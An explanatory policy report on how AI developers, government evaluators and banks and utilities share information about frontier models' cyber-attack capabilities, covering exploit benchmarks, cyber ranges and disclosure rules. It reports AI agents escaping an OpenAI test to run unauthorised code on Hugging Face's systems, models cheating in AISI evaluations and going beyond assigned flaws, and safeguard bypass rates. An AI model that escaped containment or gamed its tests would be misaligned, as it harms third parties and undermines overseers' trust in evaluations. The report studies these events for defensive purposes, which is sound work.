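# How AI developers and regulated defenders share information about AI-enabled cyber capabilities

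## What defenders need to know and who holds the information

Banks, payment systems, power utilities, water companies and hospitals run on software that other companies write, and that software contains flaws. By the spring of 2026, the most capable AI models could find many of these flaws and turn some of them into working attacks with little human help. The handful of companies that build these models and a few government bodies test what the models can do, but withhold some of the results, often for good reasons. The organisations that would have to withstand an AI-assisted attack mostly learn about the models second-hand. How to give them better information without helping attackers is a new and unsettled policy question.

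A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A regulated defender is an organisation, such as a bank, payment system or power utility, that must protect a critical service under public supervision.

Several other parties hold information that defenders need. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train and test frontier models and monitor how customers use them. Government evaluators, mainly the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), run their own tests. Software vendors write and fix the programs that everyone else runs. Security firms such as CrowdStrike sell monitoring and investigate break-ins, so they see attacks across many clients. Supervisors, including central banks and the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), oversee the regulated defenders but rarely the developers.

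The most important events took place between April and July 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model strong at finding and exploiting software flaws, and released it only to organisations it had approved, through Project Glasswing. On 2 June the US President signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave the Treasury until early July to form a clearinghouse, a central body that collects, checks and ranks reports of flaws and passes them to those who must act. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026) gives its name as Gold Eagle. Developers began disclosing break-ins by their own AI agents in July, when OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face reported that agents had escaped from an OpenAI test and run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems.

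### From a flaw to an attack

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a weakness in a program that an attacker could use. For example, a program might never check the length of the messages it receives, so an overlong message spills into memory meant for something else. The flaw alone harms nobody. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw, such as a message built so that the spilled part runs as the attacker's instructions. An attack begins when somebody sends that message to a real machine, and it usually takes much more work to complete. Crisanto and colleagues point out that attackers still have to choose targets, keep their access and avoid detection.

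A patch is the vendor's fix for a flaw in a program. A zero-day is a flaw that the vendor doesn't know about, or hasn't patched, when attackers first use it. Definitions vary slightly. The US standards body NIST defines a zero-day attack as one on a previously unknown vulnerability, and TechTarget's *zero-day (computer)* calls a flaw an "n-day" as soon as it is public.

A patch protects only the machines that have installed it. A skilled attacker can compare the program before and after the patch, work out what the flaw was, and build an exploit for machines that still run the old version. The time between the fix and its general installation is called the patch gap. Building such an exploit used to take weeks, but Mythos Preview does it in hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities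 in hours* describes the Firefox part of Anthropic's trial, in which researchers gave the model 18 security patches for the browser's JavaScript engine and it built working exploits from eight of them. The first came within an hour of the patch, 18 days before the Firefox release that would carry the fix to users. Anthropic also counted eight complete exploit chains from 21 patches to the Windows kernel, whose source code is not public. Each chain gave a low-privilege user full control of the machine.

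The developer was testing its own model in a laboratory, and an exploit that works in a test still has to get through a defended network. FS-ISAC, the financial sector's information sharing and analysis centre, through which member firms exchange warnings, is more cautious. Its *Sector Risk Advisory* on AI and third parties states that fully automated exploit-writing has not yet been consistently demonstrated at scale. The two views are compatible, because eight out of 18 is not reliable, but it is enough that a bank can no longer count on having weeks to patch before an exploit appears.

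The bank also can't close the gap by itself, because it seldom owns the code. One example is the core banking system, the software that manages accounts and processes deposits and loans. The Kansas City Fed's *Market structure of core banking services providers* reports that three companies (Fiserv, FIS and Jack Henry) served more than 70 percent of the US banks in a 2022 survey, and that 61 percent of banks had been with their provider for over ten years. Some contracts give the provider sole ownership of the source code and any modification to it, so the bank must wait for the provider to write a patch. The bank also has little power to demand a faster one. The OCC (2025) describes many community banks as having lost bargaining power against their core providers, and customers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Banks Urge OCC to Increase Scrutiny of Core Service Providers* (2026) call those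 providers a "bottleneck".

Once a patch exists, any further delay in fixing the flaw comes from the customer. According to Verizon figures cited by Crisanto and colleagues, organisations in 2025 fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws that the US cyber security agency CISA defines as critical, down from 38 percent the year before. In the same data, attackers got in through an unpatched flaw in 31 percent of breaches, more often than by any other route.

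### Why critical services run the same software

Banks have sound reasons for using common technology. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) say that it makes institutions more efficient and lets their systems work together. Institutions that pay and settle with each other all day need networks that connect, and they rent the same cloud platforms and build on the same operating systems and open-source libraries. In core banking, mergers among providers and the high cost of switching have narrowed the choice further.

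A flaw in a common component exposes many institutions at once. The IMF paper identifies this correlated exposure as the main danger, with more concern about the scale and speed of familiar attacks than about any new kind of attack. It cites the February 2025 outage of the euro area's TARGET payment services and a 2023 technical fault in the Bank of England's settlement system to show that operational trouble can spill into core markets. Finance also depends on energy, telecommunications and transport, which rely on much of the same digital infrastructure, so a hospital or a water company faces a similar problem.

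Common software also helps defenders, since one patch from a large vendor can protect thousands of customers, which a patch for a bespoke system cannot do. Adrian and colleagues acknowledge that AI may be less effective against bespoke systems, but warn that many emerging economies rely for their bespoke financial software on small vendors that tend to patch slowly.

Incentives are a further difficulty. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Mythos moment?*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, that a firm's private return from finding and disclosing a flaw may be smaller than the benefit to the whole system, especially when many institutions share the code. A bank that pays to search a shared library bears the full cost but gets only a fraction of the benefit, so banks will search and disclose too little. Attackers don't have this problem, and they need only one way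 in, while defenders must guard every system all the time. This is the best argument for organising information sharing collectively instead of leaving each bank to buy its own information.

### Four things that go by the name of information

Discussions of "sharing information" on AI and cyber risk tend to conflate capability information, vulnerability findings, threat information and access to the model itself. For example, the claim that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days gave banks evidence of the model's skill, but it is easily mistaken for a list of flaws they could fix. Anthropic explained at the time that over 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched and that disclosing their details would be irresponsible.

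Capability information covers which cyber tasks a model can do, how reliably and at what cost. The developer has it first, followed by any government body that tests the model. Defenders can use it to judge how fast and how cheaply attacks may come, and so how much to spend on preparation and how soon. Aldasoro and colleagues, for example, estimate that a full attack chain costs $5,000–10,000 on Mythos Preview and as little as $50–100 on the cheapest models. These figures are based on the price of about 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). A cheap model may not complete the attack with that many tokens, so a defender would also want to know the success rate. Executive Order 14409 provides for a classified process to assess models' cyber capabilities, with results going to AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". It does not name banks or utilities among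 the recipients.

A vulnerability finding is a report of a specific flaw in a specific piece of software, whether a person or a model found it. The finder usually tells the vendor first, under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting the flaw privately and publishing it once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. Defenders need a finding to know which program to repair or switch off, but most learn of the flaw late, from a public notice with a patch attached. Aldasoro and colleagues count about ten newly published critical flaws a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. They warn against attributing the whole rise to AI, since the software industry and the number of people who search for flaws have also grown. The clearinghouse in the executive order handles vulnerability findings.

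Threat information covers how attackers, or AI agents acting without authorisation, have used models against real systems. Developers see part of it in their usage records, while victims and security firms see other parts. Crisanto and colleagues describe an Anthropic study of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic sorted 13,873 observed actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and found that the most common aim was to impair the victim's security controls. Defenders can watch for such attempts. The sample is limited to people Anthropic caught, and it ends before Mythos Preview. Nobody has comparable records for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on a private machine. The executive order directs prosecutors to pursue criminals who use AI to break into computers, but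 it sets up no channel for passing threat information to defenders.

Access to the model is permission to run it, either to test what it can do (evaluation access) or to look for flaws in an organisation's own systems (access for defence). The developer decides who gets either kind, though the executive order proposes a voluntary framework under which the government would help choose the early partners. The order also directs CISA to ease access to security tools, including frontier models "where appropriate", for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. With access, a defender can investigate questions about its own systems that outsiders are unlikely to ask.

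### One bank on the day of an announcement

Suppose a regional bank in the United States has a small security team. It rents its core system from one of the three large providers, runs Windows on staff computers, and has a mobile app that its own programmers built on open-source libraries. An AI developer then announces a model that finds flaws in this kind of software and approves a few dozen organisations to use it, but not the bank. Regional banks were in this position in the early weeks of Project Glasswing, as *The banking industry is not ready for a world of AI-boosted hackers*, an opinion piece in American Banker, complained. What the bank should do on the day of the announcement depends on what other information it receives.

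A bank that has only the announcement and a credible account of the model's skill has nothing new to patch, because it does not know which product is flawed, but it does have a budget decision to make. SouthState's *How to explain the Claude Mythos risk to your bank board* suggests that directors stop asking whether the bank patches on time and ask how much risk of exploitation they will tolerate while a patch is pending. The bank may then pay for staff who can test patches overnight, or for dividing the network so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest. It may also ask its vendors harder questions. FS-ISAC's vendor questionnaire lists deadlines of hours or days for critical flaws as a sign of a good vendor, and a fixed monthly or quarterly patching cycle as a red flag.

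Now suppose the bank receives a finding that one version of the remote-access software in its branches has a critical flaw, for which the vendor has just issued a patch. Somebody must decide whether to install the patch tonight and risk breaking a payment connection, or wait for the weekend and leave the flaw open until then. FS-ISAC is concerned about the first risk because the sheer number of patches could make systems unstable. If no patch exists, the bank can disable the feature or take the machine off the internet. These decisions are the same whether an AI model or a person found the flaw.

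Threat information would lead to a detection rule. The bank might learn that intruders who use AI models have begun to switch off a server's monitoring program before copying data from the server. Its security team can then set an alarm that goes off when that program stops on any server outside planned maintenance. The alarm doesn't fix the flaw that let the intruder in, but it works for any such flaw, including a zero-day that no vendor knows about. Threat information is also the kind least likely to arrive on the day of the announcement, because attackers must use a model before anyone can describe how they use it.

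With access, the bank could also run its own test, which would be useful because no clearinghouse will rank the flaws in one regional bank's app. It would make sense to start with the mobile app, the firewall settings and the links to its core provider, since SouthState says many of the flaws Mythos finds are in the connections between systems and at partners. But the test needs people who can tell a real flaw from a false alarm, and Community Banking Connections' *Cybersecurity Threats and the Risk Posed to Community Banks* lists difficulty attracting such staff among the problems particular to small banks. The bank probably could not test the core system itself unless the provider agreed.

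For many small banks, then, having their own access may be worth less than it appears, because the code that matters most belongs to their core system providers. According to American Banker's *It's time for community banks to break free of core limitations*, another opinion piece, Fiserv has an arrangement with OpenAI, FIS with Anthropic and Jack Henry with Google. Some community bankers told ProSight, a banking association, that they would rely on industry groups and on the big banks as "canaries in the coal mine". On 23 October 2026, the Independent Community Bankers of America and OpenAI offered a more direct route by announcing subsidised access to OpenAI's defensive tools for eligible member banks, according to Business News This Week's *ICBA, OpenAI Announce Strategic Alliance to Bring Frontier AI Cybersecurity Capabilities*. That should help a bank protect its own app and network.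 The provider would still test the core system and see the findings, and the bank would receive only a patch.

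## What capability tests tell a defender and what is withheld

A bank that cannot run a new model has to judge it from other people's tests. Evaluators mostly use three kinds. Capture-the-flag tasks test single skills, exploit-writing benchmarks test whether the model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, and cyber ranges test how far it can get inside a simulated network. A model can do well on one kind and badly on another, so a security chief needs to know which kind of test produced a reported score and how the evaluators ran it.

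### Capture-the-flag tasks

In a capture-the-flag task, the evaluator hides a secret string, the flag, in a deliberately weak system, and the model must find and exploit the weakness to retrieve the flag and submit it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a suite of 96 such tasks, graded by the experience a person would need, from "technical non-expert" (such as a data analyst) to "expert" (usually ten years or more). According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73 percent of the time. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

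AISI also uses these tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. Experts were timed on over a third of the tasks, and AISI estimates the times for the rest. It then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

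Fitting a curve to the horizons of the best models of each period gives a doubling time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports an estimate of 8 months made in November 2025 and one of 4.7 months made in February 2026. At 8 months the horizon grows nearly threefold in a year, and at 4.7 months almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, were well above both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether they are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and its suite may be too easy to tell. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

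### Writing exploits

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 test cases built from real, known flaws. Of these, 520 are in open-source programs such as OpenSSL, 185 in V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome) and 193 in the Linux kernel. OpenAI's agents were attempting this benchmark when they broke into Hugging Face in July.

The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but by default not the patch. It has two hours to turn the trigger into an exploit against a separate copy of the program. Only code running with privileges the model should not have can read the flag. If the model submits the right flag, another AI agent reviews the record of the run to check whether the model used the intended flaw.

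In one V8 run, GPT-5.4 began with a five-line script that crashed a debugging build of the engine but only produced an error on the normal build. The model worked out the cause and rewrote the script to read memory beyond the end of an object. It used the addresses it found there to read any memory in the process, then made the program run a command it chose. GPT-5.4 failed when the researchers switched V8's usual defences back on.

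The main results also come from runs without those defences. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws, GPT-5.5 exploited 120, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, exploited 15. An average attempt by GPT-5.5 cost about $35, or roughly $260 per success when failures are included. The researchers then repeated the successful cases with standard protections on, including one that loads a program at random memory addresses so that an attacker cannot predict where anything is. Mythos Preview still succeeded in 45 of its 157 cases and GPT-5.5 in 21 of its 120.

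*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) keeps all of V8's defences on but gives the model the patch, which makes it closer to the patch-gap problem that banks face. It covers 41 V8 flaws and divides the work into 16 stages, from reaching the faulty code, through crashing the program and reading its memory, to running arbitrary code. Mythos Preview reached the last stage on 18 flaws. Of eight publicly available models, only GPT-5.5 did, on one flaw and only when run in its developer's own command-line tool.

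ExploitBench scores are easy to misread because the benchmark gives credit for partial progress. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI used it to test Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32 percent without achieving arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models achieved it on 20 flaws on average, and The Decoder gives the average score of the leading US models as 76.2 percent.

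By September, ExploitBench could no longer separate the best models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent. OpenAI was worried about contamination, meaning that the model's training data may have included these flaws or their exploits, so it built a new set from 20 V8 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra scored 39.0 percent on the new set and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5 percent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. The drop from 100 to 39 percent does not measure contamination exactly, since the newer score seems to count only full code execution. The newer score is still the better guide to what Astra can do with an unfamiliar flaw. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test.

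The other autumn figures support the same conclusion. noze lists ExploitGym scores of 42.4 percent for Astra, 30.4 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 30.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 22.0 for Claude Opus 5. Mythos Preview's 157 successes in the spring come to 17.5 percent, though the set-ups may differ. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 in tests the firm ran with OpenAI. OpenAI's own results for Astra reflect the access it gives approved defenders, so an ordinary customer would not get the same performance.

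### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI's main cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines on four subnets. The attack path has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, works alone and can use up to 100 million tokens.

| Model | Complete attacks | Average steps (of 32) | Evaluator |
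|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | AISI |
| Mythos Preview, April checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 22 | AISI |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | – | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | – | 11 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 | 17 | UK AISI and CAISI |

Articles about Mythos Preview disagree partly because AISI tested two checkpoints (versions of the model saved at different points in its development). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) relays a sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 does about as well as Mythos Preview in many cyber tests. On this range, GPT-5.5 matched the April checkpoint but not the newer one. GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten attempts and the newer checkpoint in six of ten, a difference that could easily be luck with so few attempts.

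AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger. It is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system of the kind that a power station or waterworks uses. The April checkpoint never completed it, and the newer one did so in three of ten attempts. The April failure doesn't offer a utility much reassurance, because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range, so the result is little evidence of how it would have handled the industrial equipment.

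Defenders have fewer government results for the models of autumn 2026. On 25 November AISI's blog listed a post about unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra in simulations, but none about its performance on either range. The public evidence about Astra's skill comes mainly from OpenAI and a firm that worked with it.

### From a score to a real network

AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it has access to the network. AISI's test ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also deliberately built an attack path into the ranges, which a real network may not have.

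The lack of defenders on the range could matter a great deal. Suppose that a bank's monitoring has a 5 percent chance of catching an intruder at each of the 32 steps, independently. The intruder then gets through unnoticed about 19 percent of the time (0.95 to the power of 32), and a model that completes six attacks in ten on the range would complete about one in nine against the bank. The 5 percent is made up, and a model that had to avoid alarms might behave more quietly. But to use a range score, a bank needs an estimate of its own detection rate, which it has to get from its own exercises.

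Limits on tokens and time also make the models look weaker than they are, because an attacker with money can run a model for longer than an evaluator can. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. When Wang and colleagues extended the time limit on ExploitGym from two hours to six, Mythos Preview kept finding exploits, while Opus 4.6 had nearly stopped after 30 minutes.

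None of these tests includes an old core banking system, and ExploitGym also leaves out Windows, iOS and Android. Adrian and colleagues suggest that AI may be less effective against bespoke software, but these benchmarks don't test that. A bank's Linux servers and browsers are much closer to the software tested.

A security chief can reasonably infer that an intruder with a foothold in a poorly monitored network may no longer need a skilled team to take over the rest. Checking that standard memory protections are on everywhere also makes sense, since they stopped most of the exploits in ExploitGym. But the chief cannot tell from these tests how likely an attack on the bank is to succeed, and a low score does not guarantee safety. Kimi K3 did not achieve code execution on any of ExploitBench's flaws, yet it took over AISI's simulated network once.

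### Closed evaluation and restricted access

A closed evaluation is a test whose full methods and results are not published, run by the model's developer, a government body or a contractor. Restricted access means that only some people may use the model. The two are easy to confuse because Mythos Preview was subject to both, but either can occur without the other. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights, so anyone can run the model, but AISI and CAISI tested it partly on private benchmarks. Very few people could use Mythos Preview, but Lee and Brumley tested it on a benchmark whose code is public. Their evaluation was still only partly open, because they published full transcripts only for the public models.

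Evaluators and developers keep back four main things:

- **Details of unpatched flaws.** OpenAI is disclosing Astra's two V8 zero-days to the software's maintainers and has not described them publicly.
- **Task sets.** OpenAI's newer V8 set is internal, and AISI and CAISI keep some of their benchmarks private.
- **Full results from runs with safeguards removed.** Developers often publish the scores from such runs, but not the working exploits. OpenAI reports that Astra broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system, without naming either product.
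- **Contractors' reports.** Outsiders usually see a summary, such as Irregular's article on Astra, while the developer that commissioned the work may know much more.

### Does the argument for withholding hold up?

The case for publishing only summaries rests on the assumptions that details would help attackers, that summaries are enough for defenders, and that attackers cannot easily learn the same things elsewhere.

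Details of unpatched flaws plainly help attackers. Records of test runs plausibly do too, since Wang and colleagues warn that skilled attackers could turn a model's partial attempt into a working exploit. The claim that details help attackers is much less convincing for old flaws. Lee and Brumley released their code, test environments and transcripts for V8 flaws that already had patches, which an attacker could have read anyway.

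The best reason to keep task sets private is that future models might otherwise train on them, as OpenAI feared with Astra and ExploitBench. This is a good reason, but it concerns the accuracy of the tests and has little to do with attackers. It also doesn't justify withholding the results. A success rate, published with its cost and test conditions, might help an attacker choose a model, but not build an exploit.

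Whether a summary is enough for defenders depends on what it contains. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. A bank could take that as a reason to speed up its preparations, but could not use it to decide which ones to prioritise. The ExploitGym results are more useful because Wang and colleagues break them down by type of software, with and without defences. With defences on, 17 of Mythos Preview's 38 V8 exploits still worked, but only 25 of its 107 exploits against ordinary programs did. A bank can use these figures to decide which machines to protect first.

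A single score can also hide how the evaluator chose to count successes. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in ExploitGym, but Wang and colleagues count only 120 successes because in the other 90 cases the model got in through a different flaw from the one it was given. Their choice is right for comparing models on the same task, but a defender should care more about the 210, because the model got in every time. In July, AISI reported on its blog that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Someone who sees only a headline score cannot know how the evaluator dealt with cheating.

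Withholding test findings keeps them from attackers only until attackers can run a comparable open-weight model and see for themselves what it does. After that, secrecy mainly affects defenders who have no staff to run such tests. This suggests that evaluators should set a date for reviewing what they withhold.

The argument justifies withholding unpatched flaws, working exploits and task sets that are still in use, but not the model version, the safeguards, the token budget, the number of attempts or the defences that were on. A summary with these last five details would still fit on a page or two.

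### A public trend and a surprise

Events in the spring of 2026 partly tested whether public summaries give defenders enough warning. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, argued in June 2026 testimony that the new cyber capabilities had followed a public trend, but supervisors had expressed surprise at them.

The Forum has a good case about the overall trend. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* stated that models had begun to complete expert-level cyber tasks that year, up from apprentice-level tasks in 2023. Anyone who followed AISI's work should have expected stronger models in 2026.

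The pace was harder to foresee. In November, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, which meant the time horizon would grow by about half by April. In February, it made an internal estimate of 4.7 months, which meant the time horizon would roughly double between November and April. AISI published the faster estimate in May, after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already exceeded it. A supervisor who relied on the November estimate would have underestimated the growth, and one who had seen the February estimate would still have been surprised, though less so.

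AISI may have wanted to check its February estimate before publishing it, which would be reasonable because the trend rests on a small number of models. But a doubling time seems unlikely to help an attacker, and if AISI had published earlier, banks would have learned two months sooner that the trend had steepened. They would still have had to work out what a longer time horizon meant for their own systems.

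### Dating a planning window

Defenders can plan around the lag between closed and open-weight models. Nobody can monitor or block what an attacker does with an open-weight model, so the lag is a rough estimate of how long defenders have before attackers can use a new capability unchecked.

To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, AISI tested open-weight models, looked for earlier closed models with similar results, and counted the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well on the narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. On the cyber ranges it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also finds the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6.

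Four months after the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 is 7 August, and seven months after is 7 November. A bank using these dates in July might have aimed to finish its most urgent work, such as patching every internet-facing system, by early August, and slower projects, such as segmenting its network, by early November.

These dates are much less certain than they look. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. If the lag is instead the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025, the window would run from October 2026 to February 2027. Evaluators also differ about individual models. CAISI (2026) puts DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in general capabilities, while AISI finds a five-month gap on narrow cyber tasks. The true lag may be shorter still, because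 AISI did not try to maximize the open-weight models' performance.

The calculation also assumes that safeguards on closed models work. In ExploitGym, OpenAI's default filters blocked every exploit attempt by GPT-5.5 under ordinary prompting, 88.2 percent of them before the model had used any tools. But a determined attacker would try to bypass the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of such attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59 percent of requests, compared with 91.5 percent for Astra. Other filters may catch requests that the model doesn't refuse, but a bank should not rely on having the whole window.

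The price of running a model will do little to protect defenders once a capable open-weight model is available. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on a cyber range costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro also gets the least far of these models, so these prices don't measure the cost of a completed attack.

Kimi K3 is the first check on the forecast. It was released on 16 July, with the weights to follow by 27 July, and averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16, so K3 was about five months behind on this range, within AISI's estimate. K3 also completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with three times for the April checkpoint of Mythos Preview. It was far behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, where it achieved code execution on none of the 41 flaws, compared with 18 for Mythos Preview.

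Mythos Preview caused alarm in April partly because it could take over a weakly defended network by itself. That ability was available in a less reliable form around the start of August, but the ability to write exploits for a hardened browser was not. AISI's blog listed no newer cyber test of an open-weight model as of 25 November, so its published work does not show whether one had caught up by the 7 November date. A bank with a poorly monitored internal network should assume that it has no time left to prepare.

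## Notice and testing before a model is released

AISI published its first results for Mythos Preview in April 2026, the same month Anthropic announced the model. A bank that read them immediately was already late to start preparing, because the most useful measures, such as dividing its network, take weeks or months. Developers learn much about a model's capabilities earlier, because they test it before release and sometimes during training. The steps a bank could take after an early warning depend on how detailed the warning is.

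### Four depths of early information

The most limited form of notice is a confidential briefing, in which someone from the developer or the government describes the model to a small group. It takes a few hours of the developer's senior staff time and carries some risk of a leak. Afterwards, a chief executive who attended can bring forward spending and ask suppliers harder questions. But the executive can't check what the speaker said, and the security staff who must act on it didn't hear it themselves.

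Advance notice gives defenders a release date in addition to the information in a briefing. For example, a developer might tell banks on 1 June that a model able to write browser exploits will reach approved customers on 1 July and everyone else on 1 September. A bank could then postpone optional software changes due around those dates, assign more people to patching and set a deadline for replacing old browsers in its branches. The developer takes on more risk than in a briefing, because rivals may learn its schedule and changing the date would waste defenders' effort.

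When a government agency runs a test on defenders' behalf, the developer gives a working model to people outside the company. It has to protect the model and its trade secrets while they have it, and it may have to delay the release until they finish. Defenders can then get a result from a tester with no product to sell. If the agency is free to share that result, a bank could judge which defences the model can get past, much as it does with AISI's published results, but earlier.

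Evaluation access, in which the bank tests the model itself, is the most extensive option. The bank could build a copy of its payments network, leave its monitoring on and let the model try to break in 20 times. If the security team caught 17 of the attempts, the bank would have an estimate of its own detection rate, which no outside test can provide. The estimate would be rough, since 17 out of 20 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 62 to 97 percent. AISI estimates that a long run with Opus 4.6 costs $85, so the 20 attempts would cost about $1,700, probably far less than the staff and the replica network. The developer would have to vet and monitor each additional tester, and an attacker might steal access through any of them to a model whose safeguards may be unfinished.

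Whether a bank is given access to a model for evaluation or for defence could affect what the contract allows. Terms that cover only scanning the bank's own code might not permit a simulated intrusion, and might forbid the bank to tell other banks how the model performed.

### Reporting a capability as one reports a flaw

Almost two years before Mythos Preview, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers report a dangerous capability privately, much as researchers report a software flaw. A dual-use capability, such as finding zero-days, can be used for both attack and defence. The proposal draws on interviews with 66 experts and covers biological, chemical and nuclear risks as well as cyber attacks.

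The process starts with a finder, who may be an independent researcher or work for the developer, a contractor or a government. The finder reports to the developer and to a coordinator, preferably an office in the US government. O'Brien and colleagues want Congress to require the developers of the most advanced models to report by a deadline. They cite as a precedent the law that gives infrastructure operators 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident. They would also give legal protection to whistleblowers and to companies that report. Without it, a company has reasons to keep quiet, since a leak could expose its trade secrets or damage its reputation, and a regulator might use the report against it.

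The coordinator then checks what kind of risk each report concerns and sends it to the lead agency for that risk, which would be CISA for cyber. To rank the reports, O'Brien and colleagues would adapt a scheme that CISA already uses for software flaws. The scheme sorts flaws into categories such as "Track", "Attend" and "Act", based on factors such as how easily an attacker could automate the attack and how much it would harm the public. They acknowledge that the labels need numerical definitions, since one official might take a "high" danger to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand. They estimate that an office of 15 people with $8 million a year could handle 100 to 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies.

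The lead agency would run a working group of other agencies, companies and civil society organisations, and the coordinator could send a report to the whole group at once. Reports of the most severe threats would go to the President and the National Security Council.

In the paper's hypothetical cyber example, a developer discovers during training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The coordinator informs CISA, which verifies the test and alerts the National Security Council while the developer tightens security around the model. The federal agencies responsible for each sector then work with the developer, using the model to find flaws so they can be patched. When a US adversary builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have little effect.

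The example is deliberately favourable, and its weakest assumption is the year. AISI estimated in mid-2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, and a bank that depends on a core provider might not have its patches by then. The bank would receive the patches, but it would learn about the capability itself early only if it, or a body that represents it, belonged to the working group. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the approach works only while attackers either don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. Anthropic's public announcement of Mythos Preview immediately ended the secrecy, leaving restricted access as the only protection.

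Several interviewed experts also warned that if models' skills improve in small steps, no single report will look alarming, and an office that waits for sudden jumps will miss the trend. They wanted the government to be ready to monitor models continuously, which would take more than 15 people.

### The review in Executive Order 14409

The US government has since set up a narrower process under section 3 of Executive Order 14409. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides by comparing the model's cyber capabilities with a classified threshold. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with the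 government. The order rules out any mandatory licence. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) adds that the order gives officials no authority to block a launch.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers, contractors, researchers, government testers | Developers that volunteer |
| Risks covered | Cyber, biological, chemical, nuclear, loss of control | Cyber |
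| Threshold | A shared standard, still to be written | Classified; the NSA director applies it |
| Who hears the result | Lead agencies and working groups that can include companies | Developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| What partners receive | Reports of the capability | Early access to the model |

Earlier drafts set the window at 90 days, according to Mondaq's legal summary, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The 30 days are a maximum, and they need not delay a release if the developer finishes its own work while the government tests the model. If they did delay it, defenders would lose part of their head start, because the developers of open-weight models would keep working. If those models are four months behind, 30 days of government-only access would use up about a quarter of that head start.

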